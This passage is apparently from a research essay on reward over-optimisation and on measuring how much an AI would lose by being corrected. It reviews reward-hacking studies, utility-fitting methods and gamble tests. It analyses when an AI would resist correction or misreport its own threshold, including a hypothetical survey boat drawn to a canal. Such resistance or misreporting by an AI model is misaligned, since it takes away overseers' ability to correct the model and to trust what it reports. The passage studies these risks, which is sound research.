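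The spread of ordinary scores can matter as much as the tail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are Gaussian, with correct answers scoring higher on average and wrong ones varying more. A larger search first helps and then hurts, with the turning point at roughly

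N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Here μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the turning point is about 7 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, it is about 3,000.

### Current evidence of over-optimisation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces the best-known chart of this effect, which Leo Gao and colleagues published in 2023. As they optimised language models against reward models of various sizes, the reward models' scores diverged from those of a separate reference model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that the pattern persists across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence, but each round helps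 less.

More detailed rewards haven't removed the problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a cheap AI judge checks. They also scored the models on new questions with a stronger judge not used in training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step reduced the later decline but didn't eliminate it. The stronger judge could be wrong too, but a constant bias wouldn't make its score fall while the other rose.

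*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger drop in a model trained for legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points while its answers gained citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent. A model that valued the proxy would therefore lose about 0.26 in proxy reward by returning to its earlier, more accurate behaviour. This figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring a stake, but nobody has shown that the model valued the proxy.

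The results for best-of-N selection are milder. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. Yano and colleagues used newer reward models and up to 10,000 answers per problem. Wrong answers often had more variable scores than correct ones, which they take as a sign that larger searches may frequently do harm. The two findings are compatible if many of the failures appear only in searches of far more than 32 answers.

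### Greater capability adds options

A more capable AI can search more widely, and it can also reach outcomes that were previously impossible. Suppose someone opens a 100 km canal near the survey boat's starting point and gives the boat enough fuel to use it. The canal runs 2 degrees south of due east, so its far end is 3.5 km south of the start, and the developers would never send the boat there. But under the learned reward, the far end scores 5.2 km, much more than the 1 km available on open water.

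The uncorrected boat now takes the canal. Its stake rises from 0.2 to 68 per cent of its range, and the human loss rises from 0.2 to 100 per cent, although the angle between the two rewards is still 5 degrees. The canal is dangerous because it is very long and almost perpendicular to what the developers want, so a slight tilt in the boat's values makes it attractive. If the boat knows the canal will open next year, it may already have a good reason to resist correction.

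Larger models did not clearly exploit their rewards more in Yang and colleagues' experiments. On science questions, the average score late in training was below its peak by 16 points for the model with 1.7 billion weights, 22 points for the one with 4 billion and 17 points for the one with 8 billion. But all three models are small by current standards and could only write answers, so the results provide little evidence about an AI that gains new tools or permissions.

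### Telling the cases apart

Defenders of the near-miss argument can reply that many real systems stay close to the smooth case. An imperfect proxy doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward can be too high by the same amount for every answer and still rank all answers correctly. In most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, harder optimisation never reduced the true reward.

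Weak optimisation also limits the damage. Best-of-N selection makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so if N is 64, an answer that a model gives once in a billion attempts stays very rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-N selection avoids the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. Training has no such limit, and in the earlier example it made the million-point answers ten million times as likely.

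The reply is strongest for an AI that chooses among familiar options with gradual trade-offs and won't gain many new options. For such an AI, a 5-degree error may well leave a negligible stake. The reply is much weaker for an AI that can plan over long periods or acquire new abilities.

Developers can test which case applies without knowing the learned reward, if they can state the intended one and simulate the environment. They could tilt the intended reward by 5 degrees, find the best policy for the tilted version, and calculate what an AI with that reward would lose by being corrected. For the boat on open water, every 5-degree tilt gives a stake of 0.2 per cent. In the three-state environment, the stake is zero for a tilt one way and about 79 per cent for a tilt the other way.

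A realistic environment has too many possible tilts to try them all, and random ones would probably miss the worst. Developers should therefore choose tilts that resemble likely learning errors, such as extra reward for useful intermediate steps. They can look for the two features that make Marklund and colleagues' example sensitive: a highly rewarding state that is hard to revisit, and an unrewarding state that leads to it and is easy to stay in. The therapist has both, since each patient is cured only once but can repeat short exercises indefinitely.

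For reward models, developers can instead check the quality of the top-scoring answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their data for this check and capped N at a lower value wherever the top answers were worse than average. In the six combinations where this happened, the caps improved accuracy on the other half by about 9 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted almost as well where caps would help, but the spread of the scores alone didn't predict this. The check needs answers of known quality, and it covers searches only up to the number of answers tested, so a check on 32 answers can't rule out a decline at 3,000.

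## Estimating the distance in language models

EPIC, STARC and the formula for the stake all take reward functions as inputs. A language model has no labelled reward function in its weights, so developers have to infer its values from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some that fit it equally well imply very different stakes.

### What behaviour can reveal

How much an observer can learn from an agent's choices depends on how the agent makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the simplest environments, an agent that always acts optimally reveals which policies are best but not how it ranks the rest. Its choices therefore don't reveal its stake.

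If an agent has a Boltzmann policy and the observer has the right model of the environment, the discount factor and the agent's mistakes, the inferred reward has a STARC distance of zero from the true one. Language models choose words at random and developers can read the exact probabilities, so this method could suit them, provided that those probabilities reflect reward. But if a model writes "sofa" more often than "couch", the reason is probably just that "sofa" appeared more often in its training data.

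The inferred reward may also fail in a new setting. As in the traveller example, two rewards that produce identical behaviour can rank options in opposite orders when the discount factor changes. A change in the dynamics can have the same effect. A reward inferred from a model's chats could therefore be badly wrong for the same model working as an agent with new tools.

### The offset for each prompt

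Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the training objective unchanged, so rewards under different prompts need not share a scale. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the constant doesn't change the best policy either when a model is trained to maximise reward with a penalty on KL divergence from its starting point. For a model that answers one prompt and stops, adding the constant is a simple case of potential shaping.

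The constant added to each prompt's rewards matters once a model can influence which prompts come next. Suppose a reward model scores answers about tax between 0 and 1 and answers about astrology between 10 and 11. People never compare a tax answer with an astrology answer, so nothing in the training data corrects this gap. An assistant that valued this reward over a whole conversation would steer every user towards astrology. Correcting the assistant could reduce its reward by about 10 points per answer, but its answers to single questions would not reveal this.

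Preference data can also leave gaps within a single prompt. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider data in which people compare helpful answers only with each other, and refusals only with each other. If the helpful answers score 2 and 1 and the refusals 0 and −1, adding 5 to both refusals' scores still fits the data but makes a refusal the highest-scoring answer. They recommend also collecting data on how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

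### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Developers could also ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

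P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model picks x 84 per cent of the time, the two means are one unit of combined noise apart, and if it picks x 98 per cent of the time, they are about two units apart.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utility that more capable models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

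The fitted utilities contained some disturbing values. Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives saved in different countries and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders prevents a model's habit of choosing the first option from favouring either outcome, but it can also make that habit look like indifference. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, as an indifferent model would.

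In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and domain. The held-back questions had the same format as the rest, so this is good evidence of consistency only within that format. Paul Röttger and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' answers to opinion questions can change with the formatting of the prompt.

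### Whether fitted utilities motivate a model

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect how well a model does its work. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each request said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, one the model ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the results without seeing the incentives.

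Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), and the advantage was not statistically significant in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models were capable of better work. When they were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the effect was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations. They also responded to some consequences, as their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause when success would fund something plainly harmful.

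Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference has incentive value or affects behaviour elsewhere. Their experiment supports the claim about incentives better than the claim about behaviour in general. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's utilities may therefore predict its recommendations better than its task performance.

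A stake calculated from fitted utilities could overstate how hard a model would try to avoid correction. But no model in the experiment had a chance to protect its values, so the results are only indirect evidence about resistance.

### Reading a reward from probabilities

A different method compares a trained model with the base model it came from. Suppose training maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model, where a smaller λ allows larger changes. If training finds the best possible policy, we can work backwards from the two models' probabilities to the reward:

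r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the trained model, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Developers find this *implicit reward* by calculating how likely each model is to give the same answer, taking the logarithm of the ratio and multiplying by λ. They usually can't calculate the final term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it is another undetermined offset. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, uses this relation to avoid training a separate reward model.

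Inverse reinforcement learning needs no base model. In the maximum-entropy version that Yu and colleagues describe, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Researchers look for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. For answers to a single prompt, with no restriction on the reward, the best-fitting reward for each answer is the logarithm of the language model's probability of giving it, plus a constant.

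These two methods can disagree about the same model. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, λ is 1, and the model has three possible answers. The table leaves out the unknown constants.

| Answer | Base model's probability | Trained model's probability | Implicit reward | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 60% | 50% | −0.18 | −0.69 |
| Criticise the plan | 5% | 20% | 1.39 | −1.61 |
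| Ask for details | 35% | 30% | −0.15 | −1.20 |

Suppose developers correct the model so that it always criticises weak plans. This would raise the model's implicit reward by about 1.25 but lower its reward under inverse reinforcement learning by about 0.58. The implicit reward captures only what training changed, so it misses any values the base model already had. Inverse reinforcement learning includes those values but also counts every habit of speech as a value.

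Both methods are sensitive to wording. Suppose training raises the probability of "Yes" from 20 to 40 per cent and lowers that of "Yes, it is" from 20 to 10 per cent. The implicit rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, although the two answers mean the same thing. Their combined probability rises from 40 to 50 per cent, which gives an implicit reward of 0.22. For longer answers, developers would have to add up the probabilities of a vast number of paraphrases.

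The formula for the implicit reward also assumes that training finds the best policy, but in practice training can fall well short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that training for safe answers could raise one model's average reward by 2.76 within a certain KL divergence. The best runs of two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, raised it by about 2.1. When training falls short, the model's probabilities reflect the quirks of the algorithm as well as the reward.

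### Comparing reward models directly

Researchers can compare a reward model with another reward model or with people's opinions. This measures errors in the training signal, but the trained AI's values may have other errors.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with survey responses. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages with a *softmax*, which makes each percentage proportional to the exponential of its score. The alignment score is 1 minus the average distance between these percentages and the respondents' answers, with each distance measured as a share of the largest possible distance.

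Elle used the *Wasserstein distance* for answers with a natural order, such as degrees of agreement. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts less than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". For other answers, Elle used the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is based on each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two.

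On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models, the reward models' alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The models were more similar in which groups they matched best. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, their rankings of 60 demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship groups. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the reward models away from these biases.

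The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the softmax depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, the softmax converts the scores to 73% and 27%. Multiplying both scores by 5 gives 99% and 1%, and multiplying them by 0.1 gives 52% and 48%. If the public is evenly split, the 52/48 version looks best aligned, although all three versions rank the answers identically and both EPIC and STARC would treat them as the same. This may partly explain why Elle found that absolute alignment depended mainly on the choice of reward model.

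The softmax removes the offset for each prompt, which can otherwise hide complete disagreement between two reward models.

| | Prompt 1, answer a | Prompt 1, answer b | Prompt 2, answer a | Prompt 2, answer b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

These scores have a correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson distance of only 0.10, although the two models score different answers higher on both prompts. Lee and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the average reward for each prompt, which raises the distance here to 1. When the interaction ends after one answer, EPIC's canonicalisation only performs this subtraction and adds a constant that doesn't affect the correlation. STARC's value-adjusted levelling does the same. Developers could therefore apply both distances to a pair of reward models by sampling several answers to each prompt,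 subtracting each prompt's average score and calculating the correlation.

Centring doesn't remove every effect of the prompt. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork, an open reward model, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male. To compare a model's answers to two such prompts fairly, they changed the demographic words in one answer to match the other prompt, then scored both answers under that prompt.

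### A bound based on the base model's answers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a theorem about how the difference between two reward models affects training. Suppose developers train the same base model twice, once on the true reward r* and once on a proxy r̃, and each run finds the best policy for the same λ. For any given prompt, the two policies' average true rewards then differ by at most

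(W/λ) × SD(r*) × ‖r* − r̃‖

SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward, and ‖r* − r̃‖ is the square root of the average squared difference between the two rewards. Both are calculated over the base model's answers. W is an upper bound on the factor by which training on either reward, or a blend of the two, can multiply the probability of any answer. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W is at most exp(2B/λ).

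With r* as the learned reward and r̃ as the intended reward, this becomes a limit on the stake if the present model and the corrected one are the best policies for their respective rewards, given the same base model and λ. The proof uses only the variance of the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect.

This bound has the same weakness as EPIC's. The average covers the base model's usual outputs, and W has the same role as K. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, SD(r*) is 0.5 and the two rewards are 0.1 apart. With λ = 1, the limit on the stake is 0.37, or about 18 per cent of the largest possible loss. With λ = 0.5 it is about 5.5, which exceeds the largest possible loss, and with λ = 0.1 it is about 240 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered values of λ from 0.01 to 10 in their experiments.

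Developers can reduce the distance by averaging several reward models. If the models' errors are independent and average zero, averaging 100 models cuts the typical error to a tenth of a single model's. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, perhaps because the same annotators supplied the data.

### Which values count as intended

To measure any of these distances, developers also have to decide what the intended reward represents. It could be a written specification, the preferences of annotators, or what people would want after careful reflection. These may conflict when a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan. The written specification might require honest criticism, while an annotator with a minute to compare two answers might prefer the kinder one. The same annotator might prefer the criticism after seeing a few businesses fail.

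A written specification rarely gives numerical weights to the values it lists. Rules that put honesty above kindness are compatible with a reward that weights honesty twice as heavily or a thousand times as heavily. Annotators' choices can be used to estimate these numbers, but the estimates can be misleading. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a reward only 0.41 higher, as though everyone slightly preferred it, when they may all have strong preferences and disagree.

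Reflective judgement is the hardest to observe. Mazeika and colleagues tried to approximate it with a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on American census data. They trained a model's utilities to match the assembly's preferences, and report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. However, simulated citizens may not reach the conclusions that real ones would.

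Disagreement between people also limits how small the distance can usefully be. By the triangle inequality, if the rewards of two groups are 10 degrees apart, every learned reward is at least 5 degrees from one of them. The stake from an error of that size may be negligible or large, depending on the environment. For the parcel robot, guaranteeing a small stake required a STARC distance below about 0.002. If two groups' rewards were more than 0.004 apart, no learned reward could be that close to both.

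How much an AI stands to lose from correction depends on the policy that correction would install. Once the developers have chosen a target, this loss is well defined, even if half the public dislikes the target. If they haven't chosen, an AI that plans ahead would have to average its losses over the targets it thinks likely.

### From fitted utilities to a stake

Given a target, developers could estimate the stake by listing the outcomes a model could bring about and fitting the model's utility for each one. The stake would be the utility of the outcome the present model would choose minus the utility of the outcome the corrected model would choose.

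GPT-4o's fitted utilities reportedly value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. As a rough example, suppose it could save either 100 people in Japan or 101 in the United States, and its developers value all lives equally. Its fitted utilities favour saving the 100, whereas a corrected model would save the 101. Without the correction, one more person dies. With it, the outcome is worse by GPT-4o's fitted utilities, by the equivalent of about 90 Japanese lives, because they value the 101 Americans about as much as 10 people in Japan. This assumes that the exchange rate is the same for any number of lives and that GPT-4o actually pursues its fitted utilities, which Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt.

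Mazeika and colleagues came close to testing how a model's attitude to correction depends on how much it stands to lose. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and defined the reversal's severity as the difference between the outcomes' present utilities to the model. This is how much utility the model would lose, by its present preferences, if it later chose the other outcome. In larger models, dislike of a reversal tended to increase more with severity.

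Mazeika and colleagues consider this a worrying sign that larger models are less willing to have their values changed. But the near-miss argument also predicts this result, since a model that cares about its stake should object less to small reversals than to large ones. The correlation doesn't show whether a model objects to small reversals at all, because a model that strongly objected to every reversal, and slightly more to severe ones, could get the same score as one that barely objected to small ones.

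Estimating the stake as a share of the range requires the spacing between the outcomes' utilities as well as their ranking. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, moving from the best to the middle one loses 10 per cent of the range. Cubing the utilities preserves the ranking but raises the loss to 27 per cent. The Thurstonian model infers the spacing from how often the language model's choices vary, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions about noise.

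Asking for numbers directly might not help. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, exchanging the clock for the lamp should be worth $10 to them. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. The judgments were about people's preferences, but a model's statements about its own preferences might have the same problem.

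Measuring a small stake also requires very precise utility estimates. Suppose fitted utilities run from −2 to 2, each with a standard error of 0.1, and the estimated stake is 0.04, or 1 per cent of the range. If the errors are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the stake extends to about 8 per cent of the range. Choosing the outcome with the highest fitted utility also tends to exaggerate the stake, because the fit is likely to have overestimated that outcome's utility.

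Developers could avoid fitting the spacing by offering a model gambles. The model would choose between accepting correction and a gamble in which it keeps its present goal with probability p and otherwise faces the consequences of failed resistance. The value of p at which it is indifferent is its threshold, 1 − d/(1 − f), above which it prefers to resist. If a model accepts correction when p is 90 per cent but takes the gamble when p is 99 per cent, its threshold is between the two. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models value gambles roughly consistently, which gives this method some support. But the gambles would be hypothetical, and a model that intended to resist correction would have a reason to claim that its threshold was high.
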